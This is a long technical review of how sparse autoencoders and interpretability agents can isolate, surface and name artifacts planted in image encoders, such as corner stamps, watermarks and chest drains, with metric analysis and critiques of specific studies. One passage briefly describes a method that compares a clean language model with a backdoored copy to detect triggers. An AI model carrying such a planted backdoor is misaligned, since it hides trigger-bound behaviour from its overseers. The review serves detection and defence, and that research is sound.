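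AUROC and F1 can differ widely when the artifact is rare. Suppose a latent fires on every stamped image and on 1% of clean ones. Its AUROC is at least 0.99 however many images carry the stamp. If half of the test images are stamped, its F1 is also about 0.99. But if only one image in 2,000 is stamped, as when the stamp appears on half the images in one of 1,000 equally sized classes, about 95% of the images that activate the latent are clean, and F1 is only 0.09. A person looking through a random sample of those images might never see the stamp. A latent can therefore have a high AUROC on a balanced test set and still be hard to interpret on data where the artifact is rare.

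An SAE may also divide one concept among several latents. For example, a stamp whose position varies could have one latent for the left side of the image and another for the right. Klotz and colleagues allow for this by building a small group of latents. They start with the best latent, set aside the labelled images it accounts for, add the latent that best matches the rest, and repeat until F1 stops improving. The group counts as firing if any of its latents fires. Groups of up to three consistently matched the labels better than single latents.

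If only bird photographs carry the stamp, a latent that responds to birds will have a fairly high F1 even if the stamp has no effect on it. To address this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, then checked whether the matched latents switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. Planted artifacts make this much easier, because experimenters can stamp a copy of any photograph. The score is then the share of photographs on which the stamp switches the latents on, minus the share on which it switches them off.

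Using the paired images changed the study's conclusions. With TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of bird photographs, matching scores kept rising up to 2,048 latents, but scores on the paired images peaked at a much smaller size and then fell steeply. The larger SAEs had latents that correlated with the labelled attributes without responding to them.

A different approach compares directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, take each true feature direction $f$ and find the most similar column $w_j$ of the SAE's decoder:

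$$\text{recovery}(f) = \max_j \frac{\langle f, w_j\rangle}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) pairs latents and features one to one to maximize total similarity, so no latent can count as the match for several features. Both groups chose the feature directions in their synthetic activations. In an image encoder, the artifact's direction is unknown, but experimenters could estimate it by averaging the difference between the embeddings of stamped and clean copies, if the stamp shifts all embeddings in roughly the same way.

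A latent with the right direction may still fire on the wrong images. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, every type of SAE learned more accurate directions, but F1 fell because weak activations had become hard to tell from noise.

All of these measures use knowledge of the artifact to find the latent, so they test only isolation. Testing surfacing requires the search to rank the latents without that knowledge. If a person can examine $B$ latents, recall within the review budget is the share of planted artifacts that have a matching latent among the top $B$. A random ranking of 16,384 latents has a 0.6% chance of placing a particular one in the top 100, and a useful ranking has to beat that baseline. A single planted artifact gives a recall of either 0 or 1, so a useful estimate requires many plantings.

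Checking whether a description names the artifact means comparing the two, and the comparison can be strict or lenient about near misses, such as "object in the corner" for a red square. A different test scores how well the description predicts the latent's activations. If only images of birds contain the red square, "birds" can pass this second test without mentioning the square.

| Measure | What the scorer needs to know | Stage tested |
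|---|---|---|
| Best latent or group by F1 or AUROC | Which images carry the artifact | Isolation |
| Change when the stamp is added to a copy | How to add the artifact | Isolation, without co-occurring content |
| Similarity of decoder directions | The artifact's direction | Isolation in the decoder |
| Recall within a review budget | Which latents match, with a ranking made blind | Surfacing |
| Agreement of description and artifact | What the artifact is | Naming |

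### The best of many latents

Picking the best latent after the fact flatters the SAE, especially when there are few test images. Take five stamped and five clean images, and a latent whose activations are continuous random noise. All orderings of the ten activations are equally likely. There are $\binom{10}{5} = 252$ ways to choose which five images come out on top, and only one of them puts all the stamped images there. The latent therefore separates the two groups perfectly with probability 1/252. Among $L$ such latents and with $n$ images of each kind, the expected number of perfect matches is

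$$\frac{L}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

With 16,384 latents and five images of each kind, an SAE that had learned nothing about the artifact would be expected to have about 65 latents with an AUROC of 1.0, and about 260 with an AUROC of at least 0.92. With ten images of each kind, the expected number of perfect matches is 0.09, so one perfect match is fairly good evidence. Also counting latents that are consistently lower on stamped images would double these numbers.

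Real latents are zero on most images, and the resulting ties change the figures. A latent that is zero on all ten images does not separate the stamped images from the clean ones. If a noise latent fires on 1% of images, the chance that it fires on all five stamped ones is one in ten billion, so chance matches of this kind almost never occur. Latents that fire often are closer to the continuous case. If the scoring program sorts the images by activation and happens to leave tied stamped images ahead of clean ones, every latent that is zero on all ten will get a perfect score.

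Real latents also respond to the content of the photographs. If the five stamped photographs show dogs and the clean ones don't, any good dog latent will separate them. Using stamped and clean copies of the same photographs solves this, but a scorer might then use a weaker criterion and count a latent as a match whenever its activation rises in all five pairs. Adding a stamp can slightly change every active latent, and one that moves up or down at random would pass with probability 1/32. At that rate, about 512 of 16,384 latents would pass by chance.

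Experimenters can guard against accidental matches by choosing the latent on one set of images and scoring it on another. Of the 65 in the continuous case, we would expect only about 0.26 to separate a second set of five stamped and five clean images. Experimenters can also shuffle the "stamped" and "clean" labels, pick the best latent again, and repeat this many times to see how high the best score gets by chance.

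### Untrained dictionaries and blank images

An SAE with random weights is another useful baseline. Klotz and colleagues found that the matching scores of untrained SAEs rise with dictionary size, because more latents give more chances of an accidental match. They therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE of the same size gets under the same matching procedure. Trained SAEs still scored clearly higher than untrained ones, but well below a linear probe trained on the labels. Even an untrained latent can respond to a strong artifact, because it is a random combination of the embedding's entries. If an untrained latent responds to the artifact as well as the best trained latent does, training the SAE did not help isolate the artifact.

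Some established measures fail this check. The monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity among images that activate a latent, was about the same for trained and untrained SAEs. A measure of how well the SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original embeddings was higher for the untrained SAE. The score on paired images best separated trained from untrained SAEs, and it fell almost to zero without training.

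Korznikov and colleagues found similar problems in language models. They trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Automatic descriptions of these SAEs' latents were almost as accurate as those for ordinary SAEs (0.88 against 0.90). A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activate their latents. Some trained latents in two of the four layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

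An experimenter who chooses an SAE for its low reconstruction error also can't assume that it has a latent for the artifact. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average, and trained four types of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

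*SynthSAEBench* reports more encouraging results, partly because of how it calculates the score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. The best SAE type reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression trained on the true labels. But they averaged over latents, each matched to its closest feature, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower the score. Averaging over features, as Korznikov and colleagues do, is better for planted artifacts because an artifact that no latent represents then counts as a miss.

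In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same synthetic data to check the benchmarks. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, looks well suited to planted artifacts. It trains a classifier on data in which two features always occur together, removes the latents most associated with the unwanted one, and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did. When the benchmark removed 500 latents, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

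Picking the single latent that best predicts a feature did better, with a correlation of 0.70 for features common enough for the SAE to represent. Features too rare to get a latent served as a negative control, and their correlation was 0.01, as it should be. The equivalent control for planted artifacts is to score the SAE on a stamp that was never in its training data.

Choosing where to read the embedding can also create a match. The 2026 benchmark *Sparse Groundings* uses the vectors for small image patches to test claims about what vision encoders represent. In one test, a probe receives the vectors for the patches that cover an object and predicts which cell of a 7 by 7 grid the object is in. For the encoder SigLIP 2, the probe's accuracy was 0.991 with the original image and 0.998 with patches from the same places in a blank image. The patch vectors encode their own positions, so the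 choice of patches was enough to reveal the object's location. The blank-image accuracy was at least 0.978 for all eight representations in the benchmark, two of which came from SAEs.

A stamp that is always in the top left corner creates the same risk. If experimenters compare the patches under the stamp with patches elsewhere in the image, a latent for "top left corner" will look like a perfect stamp detector. Comparing the same patches in stamped and clean copies avoids this error. *Sparse Groundings* also found that probes could identify an object from patches that did not cover it, because encoders spread information across the image. A latent that fires far from the stamp may therefore still be responding to it, and a score that counts only activity under the stamp would miss that latent.

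## Whether sparse dictionaries isolate a planted artifact

A sparse dictionary isolates a planted artifact if one of its latents responds to the artifact and to nothing else. The dictionary may instead merge the artifact with the class it accompanies, so that one latent represents, for example, a bird with the artifact. Or it may split the artifact over several latents, each of which responds to only some of the images that contain it. The outcome depends largely on which images contain the artifact and how large the dictionary is.

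### Why the artifact merges with its class

Suppose an encoder represents birds along a unit vector $c$ and a stamp along a perpendicular unit vector $a$. If we ignore everything else in the image, a clean bird has the embedding $c$ and a stamped bird has the embedding $c + a$.

If every bird carries the stamp and nothing else does, the embeddings contain $c + a$ but never $c$ or $a$ alone. A single latent along $c + a$ can reconstruct them all, and the data contain nothing that would let the SAE separate the bird from the stamp.

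Leaving some birds unstamped gives the SAE two kinds of embedding to rebuild, but this still doesn't produce a latent for the stamp alone. Compare two possible dictionaries, both with directions of length 1:

| Directions of the two latents | Activations, clean bird | Activations, stamped bird | Sum, stamped bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ and $a$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $c$ and $(c+a)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 and 0 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

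Both dictionaries can rebuild every embedding exactly. But the sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations, so training favours the dictionary with the merged latent.

The merged latent fires on every stamped bird and on no other training image, so its F1 is 1. It may also pass the test with stamped copies of other photographs, such as a tractor, because the SAE's encoder can detect the stamp from $a$ alone. But the latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $a$, and removing the latent from a stamped bird's embedding removes the bird along with the stamp. The ordinary bird latent does not fire on stamped birds, an effect known as feature absorption. Experimenters can check for it by comparing the bird latent's activations on clean and stamped copies of the same birds.

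Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary of this kind must meet. One of them has a simple consequence for pairs of latents. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of latents $i$ and $j$, let $z_j$ be the activation of latent $j$, which is zero on some images, and let $m_j$ be its average. Then

$$\min_{z_i = 0} \frac{z_j - m_j}{m_j} \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{z_i = 0} \frac{z_j - m_j}{m_j}$$

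where the minimum and maximum are over the images on which latent $i$ is off. Take $i$ to be a bird latent and $j$ a stamp latent. If only birds carry the stamp, the stamp latent is off whenever the bird latent is off, so the fraction is always $-1$ and $\cos\theta$ has to be 1. The two latents would have to point in the same direction, which means that a dictionary with separate latents for birds and stamps can't be optimal.

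A stamped image without a bird changes this, because the stamp latent's activation on that image is above its average. The allowed range then extends past zero, so the two directions can be perpendicular. With the roles of stamp and bird reversed, the same condition requires some birds without stamps. A pure stamp latent therefore needs both stamped images without birds and unstamped images with birds. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a single image of each kind is unlikely to be enough in practice.

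### Why a larger dictionary may split it

Merging also takes more latents when the stamp appears in many classes. If ten classes carry the stamp, the SAE needs ten merged latents, such as "stamped bird" and "stamped truck", to replace one stamp latent. In a small dictionary, those latents would reduce the loss more by representing other features. A large dictionary may have room for them, and each merged latent still reduces the sparsity penalty. Dorrell shows that in an extremely wide dictionary, every direction that occurs in the data gets its own latent. Enlarging an SAE can therefore split a good stamp latent into narrower ones. The groups of latents that Klotz and colleagues build for scoring would still capture the stamp, but someone inspecting the latents one by one would find stamped birds under one latent and stamped trucks under another.

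Dorrell's analysis covers dictionaries with a sparsity penalty, not the TopK variant. Merging may also benefit a TopK SAE, since it can use only $K$ latents per embedding and merging frees one of them to represent something else.

Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions on their training dataset but increasingly failed them on less similar datasets. If SAEs for image encoders behave the same way, the choice of training images matters. An SAE trained on the planted data learns from embeddings in which the stamp and the class occur together. An SAE trained on a broader collection, with similar stamps on all sorts of images, would be more likely to learn a separate latent for the stamp. A blind search could use such a collection, because choosing it doesn't require knowing what was planted, but if the collection contains nothing like the artifact, the SAE may have no latent for it.

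No published study seems to plant an artifact during CLIP-style training and then look for it with an SAE. Three studies answer parts of the question. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, trained a network on a planted watermark and recovered it, but their method was only related to an SAE. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had language-model agents look for spurious features among SAE latents, but in an unmodified encoder. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* applies SAEs to CLIP, but it selects latents using labels for the spurious attribute.

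### A watermark on chess pieces

Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish bishops, knights and rooks, using about 70% of a set of 210 pictures of online chess pieces. They printed the word "rook" in the top left corner of half the rook training images, or about 17% of all training images.

The network classified 93% of clean test images correctly. When every test image carried the watermark, accuracy fell to 34%, because the network classified every piece as a rook. The experiment had no control network trained without the watermark, but this result leaves little doubt that the network relied on the watermark.

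The search method learns two directions for each concept. The network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a grid of 2 by 2 cells and describes each cell with a vector $x$ of 16 numbers. A detector for concept $i$ computes

$$y_i = \sigma(w_i^{\top} x - b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $w_i$ is the decoding direction and $b_i$ is a threshold. The encoding direction describes how the vector changes as the concept gets stronger. The method estimates it as

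$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,\, w_i^{\top}x]}{\mathrm{var}[w_i^{\top}x]}$$

using only cells in which the detector finds the concept. The two directions usually differ, because a good detector also has to cancel out other things that vary in the same vector.

The method trains all the detectors together, without labels. It favours outputs near 0 or 1, few active detectors per cell, and a wide margin between cells with and without a concept. It penalises detectors that fire almost nowhere or too often, and it pushes each $w_i$ to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts. A further term shifts the vectors until every detector is at its decision boundary, and rewards directions for which this shift makes the network's class prediction as uncertain as possible. This term favours concepts that affect the network's decision. Ordinary SAE training cannot do this because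 it doesn't use the network's predictions.

An SAE also has two directions for each concept, one in its encoder for detecting it and one in its decoder for writing it. But the method of Doumanoglou and colleagues doesn't try to rebuild the vectors, so the argument about merging doesn't carry over directly. They also used no more directions than the vector has entries, whereas an SAE usually has many more. They did not compare their method with SAEs.

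The method isolated the watermark by three measures. With six directions, one detector matched the watermark with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.85, which is the area where the detector fires on the watermark divided by the total area covered by either. The watermark's direction, computed from the known stamped and clean images, had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the learned encoding direction. Moving the vectors along the learned direction consistently raised the network's score for rook and lowered its scores for the other two pieces.

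Surfacing the watermark was easy because a person can look at all six detectors. The experiment also wasn't blind. Doumanoglou and colleagues knew about the watermark and report that the method could identify it when they used six directions. They don't say how many other settings they tried, and someone who didn't know about the watermark wouldn't have had that reason to choose six.

They then tried to remove the watermark from the network's internal vectors without retraining:

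$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - m\,k\,\hat{s})$$

Here $m$ is the detector's output, so the correction applies mainly where the detector finds the watermark, and $k$ reduces the detector's reading to the average for cells without one. Accuracy rose from 34% to 65% on stamped images and fell from 93% to 92% on clean images. When a random direction replaced $\hat{s}$, nine of ten trials showed no improvement and one showed a 15-point gain. Using the decoding direction $w$ didn't help, so a direction that detects an artifact well may be useless for removing it.

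The correction recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the watermark, and the network still misclassified 30% of stamped bishops as rooks. An IoU of 0.85 and a cosine similarity of 0.99 therefore didn't guarantee that the watermark's effect on the network could be fully removed. The numbers are rough because the test set has only about 60 different images.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

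Fel and colleagues studied a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. They selected X-rays from the public CheXpert collection, 576 with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither. They made the drain correlate perfectly with the label by choosing which X-rays to include, without editing any of them.

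The study uses an existing X-ray encoder, RAD-DINO, without changing it and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings. It therefore tests whether an SAE separates drains from other things the encoder already represents.

The SAE had 12,288 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 latents that best separated the diseased from the healthy training images. For each one, they showed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five training X-rays that activated it most strongly, with the active areas highlighted. The model described the highlighted structure and scored it from 0 to 10. It did this under two prompts, which Fel and colleagues call the tube agent and the spurious agent:

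| | Tube agent | Spurious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Told that every training case has a drain | Yes | No |
| Asked to find | Tubes, drains, catheters and lines | Anything that isn't evidence of the disease but might correlate with it |
| Examples in the prompt | Drains, tubes, electrodes, image borders and others | Medical devices, image borders, printed text, patient positioning and others |
| Latents kept, out of 120 | 24 | 38 |

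Neither agent had access to the drain labels or the strength of a latent's association with the disease. The tube agent's search is not blind, because its prompt names the artifact. The spurious agent's search is closer to blind, because its prompt never mentions drains. It is still not fully blind, because the prompt lists medical devices and names a disease whose usual treatment a language model can probably identify.

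The spurious agent kept 18 of the 24 latents that the tube agent had kept. If the tube agent's choices were all correct, the spurious agent found 75% of the tube latents without being told about drains. But another model's judgement of five images is a weak standard. Fel and colleagues had drain labels for their images, so they could have calculated each latent's precision and recall, but they report neither.

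The presence of 24 tube latents suggests that the dictionary split the drain feature across several latents. Their descriptions differ mainly in where the drain runs, for example across the middle of the chest or across its right side. Some may respond to other kinds of tube, so the number for drains alone is probably lower.

The SAE apparently didn't merge the drain with the disease, although the two always occurred together in the classifier's training images. One possible reason is that the SAE worked on vectors for small image patches. A patch that contains part of a drain often won't contain the edge of the collapsed lung, so the two are less correlated among patches than among whole images. Using patch vectors could also help an SAE separate a corner stamp from a bird, as long as the encoder doesn't spread information about the stamp over all the patches.

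The other 20 latents that the spurious agent kept include ones for electrode leads, printed text and the edge of the image. They may be real shortcuts, since Fel and colleagues had preselected the latents for their association with the disease. But they may also be false alarms, because the agent judged only whether a structure was evidence of a collapsed lung, not whether the classifier used it, and the study doesn't test the latents individually.

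Fel and colleagues did test them together. They scored 600 X-rays by how strongly the chosen latents fired, and within each disease class they compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%. The differences between the embeddings gave them a small set of directions, which they treated as the shortcut. They also computed a drain direction from the labels. With eight directions, each agent's set contained the drain direction almost completely, with a projection length of 0.98 out of 1. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space would give about 0.10.

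They then trained new classifiers with a penalty for depending on these directions and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of disease and drain. The ordinary classifier scored 33.3%, and a classifier trained on balanced data scored 56.0%. In several cases, the classifiers trained with the agents' directions scored at least as high as the one trained on balanced data. Each combination has only 25 test images, so one image changes this score by 4 points.

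These results overstate how well the search would work for someone who didn't know about the drains. Fel and colleagues used drain labels to choose the 600 X-rays, so that exactly half of the images in each disease class showed a drain. They also chose the number of directions and the penalty strength using worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires drain labels. Only the cut from 12,288 latents to 120 needed nothing beyond the disease labels, so a blind search for a planted artifact could use the same step to find candidates.

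The study also includes a small experiment with watermarks on ordinary photographs. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with only 300 latents on DINOv3, a general image encoder, and picked out a latent for watermarks. They used it to train a golf-ball classifier to rely on the watermark when there was one and on the ball otherwise. Masking the watermark then lowered the golf-ball score by about 33%, while masking the ball in the same images lowered it by about 6%. The latent was specific enough to make the classifier depend on watermarks, but the researchers had chosen it themselves, so this experiment doesn't test surfacing either.

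### Text and backgrounds in CLIP

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* selects latents by comparing images with and without a known attribute. A latent belongs to the selected set $F$ if its average activation is higher on images with the attribute by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{\text{with}}[z_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{without}}[z_j] + \tau \,\}$$

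Joseph, Suresh and their co-authors then set these latents to zero and checked whether CLIP made fewer mistakes. They didn't train CLIP on any artifact, so the results concern what the original encoder had learned.

For printed text, they wrote misleading words on copies of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and selected latents by comparing the copies with the originals. They then added latents with similar decoder directions, for a total of 495 of the SAE's 49,152 latents. Removing these raised accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading words from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. Together, the latents isolate printed text well enough to remove part of its influence with little effect on ordinary photographs. But 495 is a large number for one attribute. CLIP may represent different words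 separately, or the similarity rule may have added latents that have little to do with text. The study doesn't report how few latents would have been enough.

The gains were smaller for two other attributes. On Waterbirds, where birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, removing background latents raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task was to classify gender and the spurious attribute was blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. When the researchers allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Applying the same rule to CLIP's own neurons had almost no effect, so the SAEs separated these attributes better than the original neurons did.

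The selection rule may explain part of the weak result on Waterbirds. Most of the dataset's training images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, so latents for waterbirds are also more active on those images, and the rule can select them. Removing these latents would remove information the task needs. The experiment with printed text avoids this problem because each photograph appears both with and without the words.

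Backgrounds may also be harder to locate. Removing the background worked best at layer 2, while removing blond hair worked best at layers 7 and 8. The researchers suggest that diffuse features become entangled with others as the image passes through the network. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) found a related difference among CLIP's latents. It took two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch, and compared where each latent fired in the area they shared. Some latents stayed on the same content, while others moved elsewhere. The stable latents tended to carry local detail, and the unstable ones tended to carry information about the whole scene. The paper didn't test artifacts, but its result suggests that a latent for a stamp would usually fire on the stamp, while a latent for a background might fire almost anywhere. A score based on overlap with the artifact's location would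 then work for stamps but fail for backgrounds.

None of these CLIP experiments tests surfacing, because the rule requires a list of the images that have the attribute. The latents it finds could serve as the answer key for a blind ranking of all latents, such as a ranking by association with a class label. A random ranking would place about one of the 495 text latents in the top 100.

### Scoring without a planted direction

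Without a planted artifact in CLIP, researchers need a substitute for the true directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the average embedding of each ImageNet class. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents recovered none of these averages, while SAEs whose training tied them to anchor directions taken from the same averages recovered about 24%.

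Class averages are a poor standard for planted artifacts because they can favor merged latents. In the bird example, if half of the birds carry the stamp, the class average is $c + a/2$. Its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the merged latent, 0.89 with the pure bird latent and 0.45 with the pure stamp latent. An SAE that fails to separate the stamp from the bird would therefore score higher than one that succeeds.

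Experimenters can also find the relevant latents by comparing the encoder with a control encoder. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares a clean language model with a copy that has a planted backdoor. It runs both on the same prompts, all of which contain the trigger, passes their internal vectors through the same SAE and selects the latents whose activations differ most. For image encoders, experimenters could do this with stamped photographs, which would again require knowing the stamp. They could also use the whole training set, stamped and clean images together. They could then rank the latents without knowing anything about the artifact, but those for a rare stamp might not stand out from the many other small differences between the two encoders. Both approaches need a control encoder, which experimenters can train but someone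 inspecting a finished model usually doesn't have.

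## Whether automatic descriptions name a planted artifact

A latent that isolates a planted artifact helps a reader who doesn't know about it only if the latent's description identifies the artifact. To test descriptions, some researchers train a network on an artifact, describe its neurons automatically, and check whether any description identifies the artifact. Others build a recogniser with a known dependency and have a language-model agent try to identify it.

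### Class names printed on photographs

An experiment in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* tested the description system MILAN on planted text. The researchers took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and printed the correct class name in the top left corner of 500 images per class. They trained a small classifier, ResNet18, from scratch on this data, then tested it on 1,000 other photographs, each with a randomly chosen class name in the corner.

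The network classified 58.8% of these photographs correctly, compared with 69.9% on data without the misleading names. Both figures appear to describe the same network, so the 11-point gap is the drop in accuracy from clean to stamped images. The experiment had no control network trained without the names, which would have shown how much accuracy falls just because the label covers part of the picture, but a small label in the corner is unlikely to hide much.

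MILAN then described 1,024 of the network's neurons, and the researchers selected the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". They removed each one separately to measure how much accuracy fell on validation images, which carried correct names, as the training images did. They then deleted more and more of the 300, starting with those whose removal reduced accuracy least. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points, or 44% of the gap. When they applied the same procedure to all neurons, the gain was below one point. The descriptions had therefore helped to find neurons that made the network vulnerable to the text.

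The researchers settled on 13 neurons by looking at accuracy on the misleading photographs, which someone unaware of the artifact wouldn't have. A rule based only on validation accuracy would have stopped at eight neurons and gained 3.1 points. The order of deletion may also have limited the gain. The printed names are correct on validation images, so the neurons that the network most relies on to read them should look important there and be among the last deleted.

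The people who chose the three keywords knew that they had planted text, so the search wasn't blind. The experiment shows that the descriptions are accurate enough to be useful to someone who searches them for mentions of text, but not that a reader who didn't already suspect text would have picked out the same neurons.

Such a reader might still have noticed that 29% of the descriptions mentioned text. To know whether that is unusual, they would need the same count for a control network, since ordinary image classifiers also have neurons for text. The same study included such a comparison for faces. MILAN identified 213 face-selective neurons in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 142 in networks trained on photographs with blurred faces. The researchers again chose the keywords themselves, but a program could instead compare the frequency of every word in two sets of descriptions.

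The planted text was also easier to name because all ten classes carried printed names. The images that most activate a general text neuron could therefore show ten kinds of object with only the text in common. If only one class had carried the text, those images would also have shared the object.

However, half the images in every class contained text, so the particular word predicted the class but the mere presence of text did not. One neuron responded specifically to the words for airlines and trucks, but MILAN described it as "words and letters", which identifies the kind of artifact but not the classes it affects.

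### Recognisers with an attached dependency

An agent can choose inputs and observe the results instead of only describing a fixed set of images. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested such agents on more than 2,000 functions of numbers and text, some of which behave differently on part of their input. One function returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, and agents could miss small exceptions.

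Much of the difficulty was in choosing inputs. Agents tended to start with everyday words like "apple" and "dog", which revealed nothing about functions that respond only to words about one subject, such as arachnids. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten ready-made inputs, two of them relevant, its score on these functions rose from 0.56 to 0.89, compared with about 0.33 for guessing.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to images with their 130 recognisers, in which a second model checks for an attribute and adjusts an object detector's score. The attributes include colours, materials, settings and the age or gender of a person in the picture. One recogniser prefers benches on beaches, for example, and another prefers vases with flowers in them. If the detector doesn't find the object, the recogniser returns a low random score. Otherwise, with $O(x)$ as the detector's score for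 image $x$, the published rule is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present} \\ \alpha\, O(x) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues write that a higher $\alpha$ means a stronger dependency, but the rule implies the opposite. With $\alpha = 0.9$, an image without the attribute would keep 90% of its score, and with $\alpha = 1$ there would be no dependency at all.

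Their results suggest that they actually multiplied the score by $1 - \alpha$. Accuracy on images without the attribute hardly changed for $\alpha$ up to 0.3 and collapsed above 0.5, although the same passage describes $\alpha = 1$ as "no discount". The agent's descriptions were also more accurate at 0.9, which Li and colleagues call the strong setting, than at 0.5, the weak setting. If this reading is right, a missing attribute cuts the score to 10% in the strong setting. In the weak setting, it cuts the score to 50% under either rule.

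#### How the agent works

The agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is told which object the recogniser is meant to detect and must find what else affects the score. It writes short programs that can retrieve the highest-scoring ImageNet photographs, generate or edit images, and run the recogniser on them. It lists hypotheses, tests them, and revises the list until it reaches a conclusion.

A second stage checks the conclusion. Another copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures and the recogniser scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent receives the results and starts another round of experiments. In one case, the agent first concluded that a teddy-bear recogniser gave higher scores to educational settings. The check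 showed that the highest scores went to images of children interacting with the bear, and the agent revised its conclusion. The agent could run up to ten rounds but usually stopped after two to four.

#### Scoring the descriptions

Li and colleagues evaluated descriptions with a predictiveness score, which uses a similar set of 20 generated images. Let $h_i$ be 1 if the description predicts a high score for image $i$ and 0 if it predicts a low one. With $s_i$ as the recogniser's actual score and $t$ as the threshold for a high score,

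$$\text{predictiveness} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\Big[h_i = \mathbf{1}[s_i > t]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of images on which the prediction is right. A description that has nothing to do with the recogniser's behaviour scores 0.5 on average.

They compared the agent with three baselines. One, like MILAN, described the highest-scoring images once, without experiments. Another was based on an earlier agent, MAIA, which runs experiments but doesn't check and revise its conclusion. The third ran the MAIA-style agent ten times and kept the most predictive description. The new agent had the highest predictiveness at both strengths, and its score rose over successive rounds. In the weak setting, its score started and ended lower, and the agent needed more rounds.

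The comparison somewhat favours the new agent, because the test used to decide when it stops is much like the one used to score it. Li and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 judge which of two descriptions was closer to the true dependency. GPT-4 chose the new agent's description over a baseline's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

A description can also be predictive without naming the attribute. For a recogniser that prefers birds on beaches, "birds near the sea" would probably separate the generated images almost as well as "birds on beaches". Generated images can also misrepresent the size of an effect on photographs. The agent's finding that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms rests on average similarities of 0.22 with a classroom and 0.17 without one. On real photographs, the averages were 0.25 and 0.23, a smaller difference. The agent also found that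 the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and in that case the difference was larger on real photographs than on generated images.

The benchmark includes reversed versions of its age and gender dependencies, such as an apron recogniser that gives higher scores to aprons worn by men. The agent's descriptions were less predictive for these, though they still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors steer it towards familiar biases. An arbitrary planted artifact, such as a red square on photographs of birds, is at least as unexpected as the reversed dependencies, so the results on the reversed dependencies are probably the better guide to how well the agent would describe one.

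The search is only partly blind, because the prompt tells the agent that the recogniser is biased and suggests looking at settings, demographics, lighting and spurious correlations. Its two example answers are a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on beaches, and the benchmark includes dependencies on the colour white and on beaches. Every recogniser has a planted dependency, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one where none exists.

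#### Two dependencies at once

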